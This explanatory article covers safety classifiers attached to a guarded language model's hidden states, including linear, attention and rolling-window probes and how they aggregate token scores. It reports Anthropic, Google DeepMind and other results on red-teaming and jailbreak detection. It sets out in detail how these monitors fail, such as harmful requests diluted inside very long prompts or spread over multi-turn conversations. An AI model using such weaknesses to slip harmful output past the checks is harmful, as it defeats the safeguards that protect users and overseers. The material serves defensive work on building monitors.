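# Safety classifiers that reuse the guarded model's forward pass

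## What it means to attach a safety classifier to the guarded model

A safety classifier is a program that scores how likely a prompt to a language model, or the model's response, is to be harmful. Companies that serve language models use these classifiers to keep harmful content, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, from reaching users. They also train the models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get past that training. The guarded model is the model whose prompts and responses the classifier checks.

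A separate classifier is a second language model that processes the same text from the beginning, so the provider has to run two models on every request. An attached head is a small classifier trained on numbers that the guarded model has already computed while processing the text. It needs little extra computation because it reuses the guarded model's work, but this reuse also causes most of its weaknesses.

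### One request, step by step

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar layers. Suppose a typical one has 32 layers and responds to a 500-token prompt with 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The model first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector, partly by using information from earlier tokens, which is called attention. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation, so the prompt produces 500 × 32 = 16,000 of them. To choose the first token of the response, an output layer uses only one, the last layer's hidden state at the prompt's last token, and converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The server then samples a token from those probabilities.

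For attention, each layer also computes a key and a value for every token. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to compute how much of each value to take in. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a token's keys and values never change once the model has computed them, and the server can store them in a key-value cache. *Stream2LLM* (2026), a paper on serving systems, gives the cache's size as $2Ld \cdot h_{kv}/h$ numbers per token, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of a hidden state, and $h_{kv}/h$ the ratio of key-value heads to attention heads (many models share one key-value head among several attention heads to save memory). With a ratio of one quarter, the invented model stores 65,536 numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is about 105 MB for the 800 tokens of the exchange.

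The model processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all 500 prompt tokens in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first response token. In decoding, it produces the other 299 one at a time. Each step runs a single token through all 32 layers and reads the keys and values of earlier tokens from the cache. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) describes prefill as typically limited by arithmetic, and decoding by the time needed to load weights and cache from memory. The paper also describes prefix caching, in which a server reuses stored keys and values when a new request begins with text it has processed before, and computes only what follows.

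A separate classifier processes the text a second time, with its own weights, hidden states and cache. To check a response during decoding, it must receive each new token from the guarded model and run it through its own layers. An attached head skips these steps and uses hidden states from one or more layers of the guarded model. Serving software ordinarily discards a hidden state once the next layer has used it, and the cache holds only keys and values, so the head must copy each state it needs when the layer produces it.

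The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, uses the names "external" and "intrinsic" guardrail for the two designs and writes the second as

$$s_t = g\left(\{h_t^{(\ell)}\}_{\ell \in S}\right)$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $S$ is the set of layers that the head reads, and $g$ is the head. By default the Ant Group team reads three layers, one each from the shallow, middle and deep parts of the model. Since $h_t^{(\ell)}$ depends only on the text up to token $t$, the head can give a score at every token without waiting for the end.

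### Two conditions

An attached head is a classifier that takes the guarded model's own hidden states as input and is trained without changing the model's outputs. Reusing the hidden states saves compute. Because the outputs stay the same, the provider can train, patch or remove the head without retesting the quality of the model's answers. Any change to the model, however, changes the head's input, so the head then needs retesting. The server may cut a response short when the head's score is high, but the head doesn't affect the model's next-token probabilities.

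Probes and retrained branches are two kinds of head that clearly count as attached classifiers. A probe is a small head, often a single weighted sum, that the provider trains while keeping the model's weights fixed. A retrained branch is a copy of the model's last layers that is trained to classify and runs alongside the originals. Other designs are less clear-cut.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes an open-weight guard that would look much like an attached head on a diagram. At every response token, a linear layer converts a hidden state of 1,024 numbers into a safe and an unsafe probability. But the hidden state comes from the guard's own language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters. Lenin and colleagues removed the part of this model that writes text and trained the rest jointly with the linear layer, initially on 478,532 responses. The finished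 guard processes a short policy statement, the user's prompt and the response, and keeps its own cache. It therefore meets the second condition, since it leaves the guarded model unchanged, but fails the first because it is a separate classifier. It can check any model whose text it receives, but it needs a second forward pass. On one H100 processor, a step takes 22.2 milliseconds for a single response, and handling 64 responses together reduces this to 0.37 milliseconds per token.

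A classifier that starts from the guarded model's weights is still not attached to that model if it runs separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built prototype classifiers by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuned copies run their own forward pass over the text and compute their own hidden states.

A provider can also ask the guarded model itself whether the text is harmful. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, includes this as a baseline. They appended a question to the prompt and measured the probability that the model gave to the answer "harmful". This method meets the second condition because it involves no training. It doesn't meet the first, because no added component takes the hidden states as input. The whole model is the classifier,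 its input is text, and the classification is one of its ordinary outputs.

A small change to that arrangement turns it into an attached head. The provider keeps the appended question, ignores the model's answer, and trains a probe on the hidden state at the question's last token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues call this a suffix probe. The question makes the probe's task easier by leading the model to gather the relevant information at one fixed position. This meets both conditions, since the hidden state belongs to the guarded model, the weights stay fixed, and the server can generate the response from the cache as it stood before the question. But the model would not have computed that hidden state without the question. Prefix caching avoids processing the prompt again, but the question's tokens still have to pass through every layer. A question of 100 tokens adds a fifth to the prefill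 of a 500-token prompt, and one per cent to that of a 10,000-token prompt. An attached head can therefore add a significant amount of computation, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the suffix may also delay the response.

Training the model to refuse fails both conditions. It changes the weights in order to change the outputs, and it produces a refusal in words rather than a score. Training the main model to classify alongside its ordinary task can meet the first condition but still fails the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues decided against this because it could have side effects on the model's performance, would leave less freedom to patch the model, and would complicate training.

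Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts written by red-teamers, whom they had paid to attack the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered this only to about 14%. Adding one classifier on the prompt and another on the response lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low probably because many attackers had reworded their questions into something milder. In a separate automated test with chemical-weapons questions, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with classifiers. These classifiers were not part of the guarded model, so the results support adding a classifier but don't show which kind to use.

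### Scores, thresholds and errors

Any classifier produces a score, and the system flags an exchange when the score is above a threshold the provider chooses. The scores below are invented.

| Exchange | In truth | Score | Flagged at 0.25 | Flagged at 0.50 | Flagged at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | harmful | 0.80 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | harmless | 0.70 | yes | yes | no |
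| D | harmful | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| E | harmless | 0.40 | yes | no | no |
| F | harmful | 0.30 | yes | no | no |
| G | harmless | 0.20 | no | no | no |
| H | harmless | 0.10 | no | no | no |
| I | harmless | 0.05 | no | no | no |

With the threshold at 0.50, the classifier wrongly flags one of the five harmless exchanges, C, for a false-positive rate of 20%. It misses one of the four harmful exchanges, F, for a miss rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches F but also flags E, so the miss rate falls to zero and the false-positive rate rises to 40%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false positives, but the classifier then misses half of the harmful exchanges. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so a miss rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

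AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows a comparison that does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The table contains 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case. D scores below C, and F scores below both C and E, which leaves 17 pairs in the right order and an AUROC of 0.85. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

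AUROC is convenient but can mislead anyone who has to run the system. It gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, while a provider with millions of ordinary users can only work at the extreme low end. False-positive rates below 1% account for one hundredth of the area. Two classifiers with an AUROC of 0.99 could therefore catch very different numbers of attacks when only one harmless exchange in a thousand may be flagged. To address this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report a "log-space" AUROC, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Its values are not comparable with those of an ordinary AUROC.

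Error rates also depend on the test set, so a threshold that works well on one kind of traffic can miss far more harm on another. Lenin and colleagues applied one fixed decision rule to all their English benchmarks. On XSTest-Response, a set of replies to prompts that sound risky but are benign, HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 5.4% of the harmless responses and missed 6.4% of the harmful ones. On WildGuardTest, which includes adversarial prompts, it flagged 4.9% and missed 30.1%.

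### From research probes to production guards

Researchers first fitted small classifiers to a network's hidden states in order to study the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, or probes, at many points inside image-recognition networks to predict what each picture showed. They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network so that measuring would not disturb it, which is the original form of the second condition. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with hardly any increases along the way. Because the networks had been built to recognise those same categories, this result is weak evidence about probing a language model for harmful text, though Alain and Bengio noted that probes could be fitted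 to other labels.

Developers of production safeguards took the other route. The most influential example is the system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2025. They wrote a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the response at every token so that the server can stop it mid-sentence. During more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on the prototype, no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get all ten test questions answered in detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which made it impractical to deploy.

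A revised version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It was tested against automated attacks rather than the human ones used on the prototype. Its compute overhead was 23.7%, the lowest among the classifier systems Sharma and colleagues compared. They estimated that figure by applying costs per token to a sample of real queries, assuming efficient caching. At that overhead, a provider running the guarded model on four machines would need roughly one more to run the guards.

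Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, later wrote that the overhead and added refusals had limited the system's deployment. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already set out to reduce the overhead. Because the guarded model has to process the prompt anyway, they tested how much of a separate classifier's accuracy they could recover from the guarded model's hidden states, using linear probes and retrained final layers. Sharma and colleagues had noted that their training data could also be used to train probes, but they thought it unclear whether methods based on a model's internals could, on their own, match separate classifiers against universal jailbreaks.

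## Probes that score a prompt

A linear probe can score a whole prompt as soon as prefill ends, before the user receives any of the response. For the invented model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,096 weights and one constant. It scores each token separately, but the provider needs one decision for the whole prompt. The rule for combining the token scores matters a lot, especially for long prompts.

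### The linear probe and its training

The probe takes its input from one layer. If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at that layer, the probe computes

$$z_t = w^\top h_t + b$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ the constant. The result is a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, +3 becomes 0.95 and −4 becomes 0.02.

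Training examples usually carry one label for the whole prompt, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless, and no labels for single tokens. The simplest solution is to average the hidden states of all $T$ tokens into one vector, $\bar h$, and train on that. Training then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the binary cross-entropy, summed over all examples:

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right], \qquad p = \sigma(w^\top \bar h + b)$$

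A harmful prompt adds 0.11 to this sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $(p-y)\,\bar h$, so each training step moves $w$ towards the average hidden state of harmful prompts that score too low and away from that of harmless prompts that score too high.

The guarded model's weights stay fixed, so developers can run it once over the training texts, save the hidden states and train many probes on them. The Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for single-layer probes and uses the layer halfway through the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead compared layers by training probes on part of their data and testing them on the rest. In Llama-3.3-70B, which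 has 80 layers, accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly declined.

### From token scores to one decision

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and contains a harmful request of ten consecutive tokens. A probe gives those ten a logit of +3 and all the others −4, and the system flags anything above 0. Averaging the hidden states before applying the weights gives the same result as averaging the logits, which is

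$$\frac{990 \times (-4) + 10 \times 3}{1000} = -3.93$$

Without the harmful request the mean would be −4, so the request hardly changes the score and the probe misses it.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed an exponential moving average to prevent this dilution. They trained the probe on means as before, but at test time they updated a running average at every token and used its highest value as the score for the prompt:

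$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t m_t$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the current token counts for half of the average, the previous one for a quarter, and so on. In the example, the average has settled at −4 when the harmful request begins. It then rises to −0.5, 1.25 and 2.13, and reaches 2.99 at the tenth token, so the system flags the prompt. A single stray token at +3 in a harmless text would lift the average to −0.5, slightly below the threshold.

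The formula above averages logits, as Kramár and colleagues did. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues applied the sigmoid first and averaged the probabilities. The two versions differ when a single token has an extreme logit. One token at +20 would lift the average logit from −4 to +8. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the same token would lift the average probability only to 0.51.

The suffix probe does not have to combine scores, because it uses only the last token of its appended question. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that it did about as well as the moving average on prompts about biological weapons. Both fell between, in performance, separate classifiers that needed roughly 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, which needed 0.6%.

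Weights that work at one position may not work at others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers fitted weights at the last token of each text and then used the highest score over all tokens. AUROC was lower in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. A provider therefore can't assume that a probe will stay accurate when the rule for combining token scores changes.

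An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It has two lists of weights, a query $q$ and a value $v$, and computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}\,(v^\top y_t)}{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}}$$

The value gives each token a score, and the query determines how much that score counts. In McKenzie and colleagues' version, $y_t$ is the hidden state. Kramár and colleagues first pass each hidden state through a small neural network and add up the results of several query-value pairs. Attention weights delay dilution but don't prevent it. If the query gives each harmful token in the example 148 times the weight of an ordinary one ($e^5 \approx 148$), the ten tokens receive 60% of the total weight and the score is +0.2. But if the prompt has 900,000 tokens, the same ten receive 0.16% of the weight and the score falls to −3.99.

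MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues introduced, removes the averaging. For each of $K$ value vectors it takes the highest score that any token reaches, and it adds up these maxima:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_t \, v_k^\top y_t$$

Extra harmless text can't dilute this score. But one stray token can determine a maximum by itself, and different maxima can come from different stray tokens.

The last rule combines averaging with a maximum. McKenzie and colleagues computed the mean score in every window of 40 consecutive tokens and took the highest. Kramár and colleagues shortened the window to ten tokens and weighted the tokens in it by attention. For one query-value pair, with attention weight $a_j$ and value score $v_j$ for token $j$, the score is

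$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

The table below applies each rule to the invented logits, with the same 148-fold weight wherever attention is involved.

| Rule | Ten tokens at +3 among 1,000 | One token at +3 among 1,000 | Ten tokens at +3 among 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.93 | −3.99 | −4.00 |
| Attention | +0.20 | −3.09 | −3.99 |
| Single maximum | +3.00 | +3.00 | +3.00 |
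| Maximum of moving average | +2.99 | −0.50 | +2.99 |
| Maximum of ten-token plain means | +3.00 | −3.30 | +3.00 |
| Maximum of ten-token attention-weighted means | +3.00 | +2.60 | +3.00 |

A plain mean over ten tokens protects best against a stray token, which raises the mean only to −3.3. But it also dilutes short harmful passages, since five tokens at +3 would raise the mean only to −0.5. Attention weights inside the window remove much of the protection if the query gives the stray token a high weight, so the attention-weighted version depends on training to keep the weight of misleading words low.

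Such words are common. McKenzie and colleagues found that their attention probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its rating when they removed the word "emergency". *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that also react to keywords, flagging discussions of game strategy. The researchers smoothed the token scores using a moving average with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. In the invented example, this would limit a stray token's score to −3.3, but the ten-token request would reach only +0.56.

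### How Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared these rules on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google used their findings when it added probes to the production versions of Gemini. The task in their comparison was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are hard to identify because they resemble legitimate security work, which in turn resembles ordinary programming.

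The small training set had 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The study also lists "hard negatives" among the training data, without a separate count. These are harmless questions that sound like attacks, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

The validation set, which the team used to choose thresholds, contained only short attacks and short ordinary traffic. The test set added long prompts, multi-turn conversations, hard negatives and jailbreaks. No prompt appeared in more than one set. All the ordinary prompts in the test set were about programming, and none of those in the validation set were.

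The team built the long test prompts by adding code from public software repositories to a request. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request was at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The team removed long attacks that matched training prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a remaining test set of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts.

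A single weighted error summarises each classifier. The published totals match a calculation that averages the error rates within three groups and then combines them:

$$E = \frac{5M + 2F_{\text{hard}} + 50F_{\text{ordinary}}}{57}$$

Here $M$ is the average miss rate over the five sets of attacks, including the jailbreaks, $F_{\text{hard}}$ is the average false-positive rate on hard negatives, and $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average false-positive rate on ordinary traffic. The weight of 50 reflects how rare attacks are among real prompts. For the moving-average probe, $M$ is 7.1%, $F_{\text{hard}}$ is 46.1% and $F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is 7.3%, which gives an error of 8.63%. For the mean probe, the three rates are 58.8%, 9.8% and 0.8%, which gives a lower error of 6.18% even though the probe misses more than half of the attacks.

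The team first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it to 5 because the thresholds chosen with the lower weight led to very high miss rates. The ranking of the probes therefore depends partly on a judgement about how much each kind of error matters.

The random seed determines a probe's starting weights. The team trained each probe design with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the gap between the mean probe and the best design was almost 4 points. It didn't help the moving-average probe, whose chosen seed had a test error of 8.6%, compared with 8.4% for the median seed and 4.7% for the best. Selecting by error on the short validation prompts therefore didn't find a seed that worked well on the test set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes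 another way to deal with variation between seeds, which is to train an attention probe with three seeds and average their scores.

### Why long prompts break most probes

The table gives the main results for long prompts and for conversations. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The team used it to search about 2,500 probe designs. The last row is a separate classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to judge the prompt.

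| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% | 5.35% |
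| Rolling attention | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% | 6.56% | 2.53% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed 229 of the 231 long attacks but only 13.69% of the short ones. The attention probe had the same problem, though less severely. Both results are consistent with the worked example, in which a short request loses nearly all its influence among 900,000 tokens.

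Taking a maximum solves this problem but increases the number of false positives. Suppose each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance that at least one of $n$ tokens does so is $1-(1-10^{-6})^n$, which is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Real tokens are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect. But adding text to the end of a prompt can never lower the maximum and may raise it, because later text never changes the hidden states of earlier tokens. A threshold that suits short prompts will therefore be too low for long ones.

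Training makes this worse for the moving-average probe. Because it is trained on means, a few high-scoring tokens in a harmless text barely raise its training loss, yet they determine its score in use. Kramár and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained an attention probe normally and switched to MultiMax for the test. That probe flagged 43.97% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 7.76% for the probe they trained with MultiMax from the start. But training with the maximum in place isn't enough on its own, because a MultiMax probe with 20 value vectors flagged 82.14%.

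A comparison by AUROC can hide this weakness. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies a different task, detecting false statements in a model's answers, and finds that taking the maximum gave the best average results in all six of its tests on long answers. On one model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points with answers of up to 256 tokens to 12.1 points with answers of up to 1,024. In each test, true and false answers had the same length limit. If longer answers raise the maxima of both kinds equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same. The Gemini probes had to apply a threshold set on short prompts to very long ones, which is much harder.

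The rolling attention probe missed seven of the 231 long attacks, against four for the moving-average probe, and flagged ten of the 812 harmless prompts, against 110. Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further experiments. In their resampling test, which estimated how the results would vary with a different set of 100 seeds, it beat the mean and moving-average probes every time and the plain attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time, so it is unclear which of those two is better. The AlphaEvolve search used some long prompts to compare candidate designs, while the rolling probe's training and validation data contained none.

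A false-positive rate of 1.23% is still high for ordinary traffic, since it means flagging about one in 80 long harmless prompts. Under the team's earlier weighting, which led to a stricter threshold, the rolling design flagged 0.37% of these prompts and missed 9.96% of the long attacks. The linear probes may also have been weaker than necessary. On a set of public classification tasks, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. The team thinks this is because it had tuned its training settings for larger probes. Better training might narrow the gap on short prompts, but it would not stop the mean from diluting a short request in a very long prompt.

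### Training on long prompts

The attention probe failed on long prompts because it was trained only on short ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut its miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34% and gave it the lowest weighted error of any probe, but made training cost 22 times as much.

The extra cost comes mainly from moving data. At two bytes per number, the invented model produces 8,192 bytes per token at one layer. A 500-token prompt takes about 4 MB, and a training set of 3,175 such prompts takes about 13 GB. That set fits in the memory of a single modern AI processor, so every training step can use all the data at once. One prompt of 900,000 tokens takes 7.4 GB, and a thousand of them take 7.4 TB. Kramár and colleagues had to divide the long prompts into batches and keep moving them between the main computer's memory and the processors' memory, and the processors spent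 much of their time waiting. A purpose-built loading system increased processor utilization about fivefold, but training still cost 22 times as much as on short prompts.

A provider that trains one probe might accept this drawback, but it matters more to a team that trains every design with 100 seeds or searches through thousands of designs. The rolling attention probe was trained without long prompts, and its weighted error was within 0.3 percentage points of that of the probe trained with them.

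### Attacks spread over several turns

None of the probes handled multi-turn attacks well. These attacks begin with harmless or ambiguous questions and become clearly malicious over several turns. The rolling attention probe missed 26.25% of them. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41%, but it also flagged 75.41% of the harmless security conversations, so a flag from it is weak evidence of an attack. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks as the rolling probe but flagged more of the harmless conversations.

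One possible reason is that the rolling probe bases its score on the ten-token window that looks most harmful, while the evidence in these conversations may be spread over several messages. Hidden states include information from earlier turns, but the model may not gather all the relevant evidence within one window. Training on long prompts doesn't solve this, since the attention probe trained that way still missed 29.34% of the multi-turn attacks.

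The 41 multi-turn attacks in the training set may have been too few, and the validation set had no multi-turn conversations for adjusting the threshold. The test set was also small. Its percentages fit 259 attacks and 61 harmless conversations, so the rolling probe's false-positive rate of 11.48% represents seven conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 22%. The conversations were also synthetic, and real attackers may spread their requests differently.

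### Where averaging works better

McKenzie and colleagues tested six rules on Llama-3.3-70B and found nearly the opposite ranking. They trained their probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which the model's answer could lead to significant real-world harm. A request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being malicious. The training data consisted of about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o, and the six test datasets included medical records, conversations about mental health and prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

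The best probes were the attention probe, the plain mean and a "softmax" probe that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. Their results differed only slightly. The two rules based on a maximum did well on only one dataset, which contains medical dialogues. A probe on the last token, without an appended question, did consistently poorly.

McKenzie and colleagues think the averages won because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its words. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" raises the score, while "research" and "purposes" receive most of the attention weight and lower it. A maximum would ignore those other words. Their texts were also shorter, at most 4,000 tokens, so dilution was much weaker than in the Gemini tests. Kramár and colleagues also found the plain attention probe slightly ahead of the rolling one on the public classification tasks, where training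 and test texts came from the same source, with a median AUROC of 0.983 against 0.979. The same team's plain attention probe missed most attacks in very long prompts, so the difference between the two studies probably comes more from the texts than from how each team built its probes.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in classifying company statements. The last token worked best for environmental topics, while a maximum worked best for social and governance topics, which were harder to detect. A provider therefore has to choose the rule by testing it on the kind of harm and length of prompt it expects.

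McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases. The best language model they used as a separate classifier caught 55%. They made the test easier than real traffic by removing texts that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, and GPT-4o also supplied the labels for both training and testing. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the separate classifiers could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user.

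Dilution appeared even in these short texts. When the researchers put a request for ways to harass people in the street after a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, the probe's score fell. Some errors came from the difference between artificial training texts and real ones, and adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved its results.

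## Heads that score a response as it is written

A user can disguise a prompt, but a useful answer to a harmful question usually has to contain the harmful information. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the hidden states of three open-weight models during jailbreaks. At the end of the prompt, these states often overlapped with those of harmless requests. As the models wrote their answers, the states moved towards those of openly harmful requests, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. A head that scores every token of the response can therefore catch attacks that a head on the prompt misses. Scoring every token also makes the head harder to train, because the available labels don't show where in the response the harm begins.

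### One label for many prefixes

Developers usually give one label to a whole exchange (a prompt and its response), but during decoding the head has to score every prefix (the text up to the current token). Suppose two responses to the same prompt begin with the same 200 tokens about the history of a nerve agent. The first then explains how to make it, and the second describes the treaty that banned it. The hidden states of those 200 tokens are identical in both exchanges, because later text can't affect them, but the first exchange is labeled 1 (harmful) and the second 0 (harmless).

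When a harmful and a harmless exchange open with the same tokens, the head must give each shared token the same probability of harm, $p$, in both. If every token counts equally in training, each shared token adds $-\log p$ to the loss in the harmful exchange and $-\log(1-p)$ in the harmless one. The sum is lowest at $p = 0.5$. More generally, the head learns the share of exchanges with that opening that turn out to be harmful. That is a reasonable forecast of the label, but the provider needs to know whether the text so far is harmful. With a threshold near 0.5, the server might cut off a harmless response, such as a history lesson.

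Labels for every prefix would solve the problem, but they take a lot of work to produce. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate classifier for streamed text, generated several continuations from each prefix, counted how many became unsafe, and had a language model check the result. Labels for single words can be wrong, since harm usually depends on how words combine. The Ant Group team found substantial label noise in FineHarm, a dataset that marks the content words of harmful sentences as harmful.

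### A loss that concentrates on high scores

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues kept the labels for whole exchanges and changed the training loss instead. During training, they replace each token's logit with the average over the last $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

One stray token has little effect, as with the ten-token means in the previous section. If harmful tokens have a logit of +3 and the others −4, at least ten of the 16 tokens must be harmful for the average to rise above zero. The probe therefore learns to detect passages that score high throughout.

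They then weight the loss at each position by the softmax of the averaged logits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy from the previous section, and $\tau$ is the temperature. At a very low temperature only the highest-scoring position counts, and at a very high one all positions count equally. The team used $\tau = 1$. The table shows the loss for an invented response with four positions.

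| Averaged logit | Probability | Softmax weight | Loss if harmful | Loss if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.006 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.047 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 1.48 | 0.98 |
| Total with softmax weights | | | 0.10 | 2.91 |

If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 1.48 with equal weights and 0.10 with softmax weights. With equal weights, most of the loss comes from the two lowest scores, so training would raise the scores of text that may be harmless. With softmax weights, the lowest-scoring position counts about 100 times less, so the probe learns to give a high score to at least part of a harmful exchange, but not necessarily all of it.

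If the exchange is harmless, the loss rises from 0.98 to 2.91, and almost all of that loss comes from the position at +3, which now counts nearly four times as much as before. The probe learns to avoid even one confident false alarm, which is useful because a single flag ends the response. Weighting by the logit's absolute value would not work, because it would give −3 as much weight as +3. In a harmful exchange, it would then penalise the probe for confidently scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

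The same weights also settle the conflict that arises when a harmful and a harmless exchange share an opening. Suppose the opening has a logit of −1, the harmful continuation +3 and the harmless continuation −1, and each counts as one position. The opening has 2% of the weight in the harmful exchange and 50% in the harmless one. If training treats the weights as constants, the harmless exchange lowers the opening's score about ten times as strongly as the harmful exchange raises it. With equal weights, the upward effect would be stronger until the opening's predicted probability of harm reached 0.5.

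### Unreliable weights early in training

The token weights come from the probe's own scores, which are arbitrary before training. The Ant Group team argues that a token that scores high by chance may get a large weight and amplify the noise. For the linear layer of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues calculated that ordinary random initialization produces logits with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Under a softmax at temperature 1, a token one standard deviation above the average would then count about 15 times as much as an average token. They initialized the layer's weights to zero instead, which makes every logit zero. A linear probe initialized this way would at first weight all positions equally. Averaging over 16 tokens also reduces the noise.

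SingProbe, the Ant Group head, changes the weights as training proceeds. With $p_t$ for the probability at token $t$, the weights are

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\beta p_{t'}/T}}, \qquad \beta = \min\left(1, \frac{\mathrm{std}(p)}{c}\right)$$

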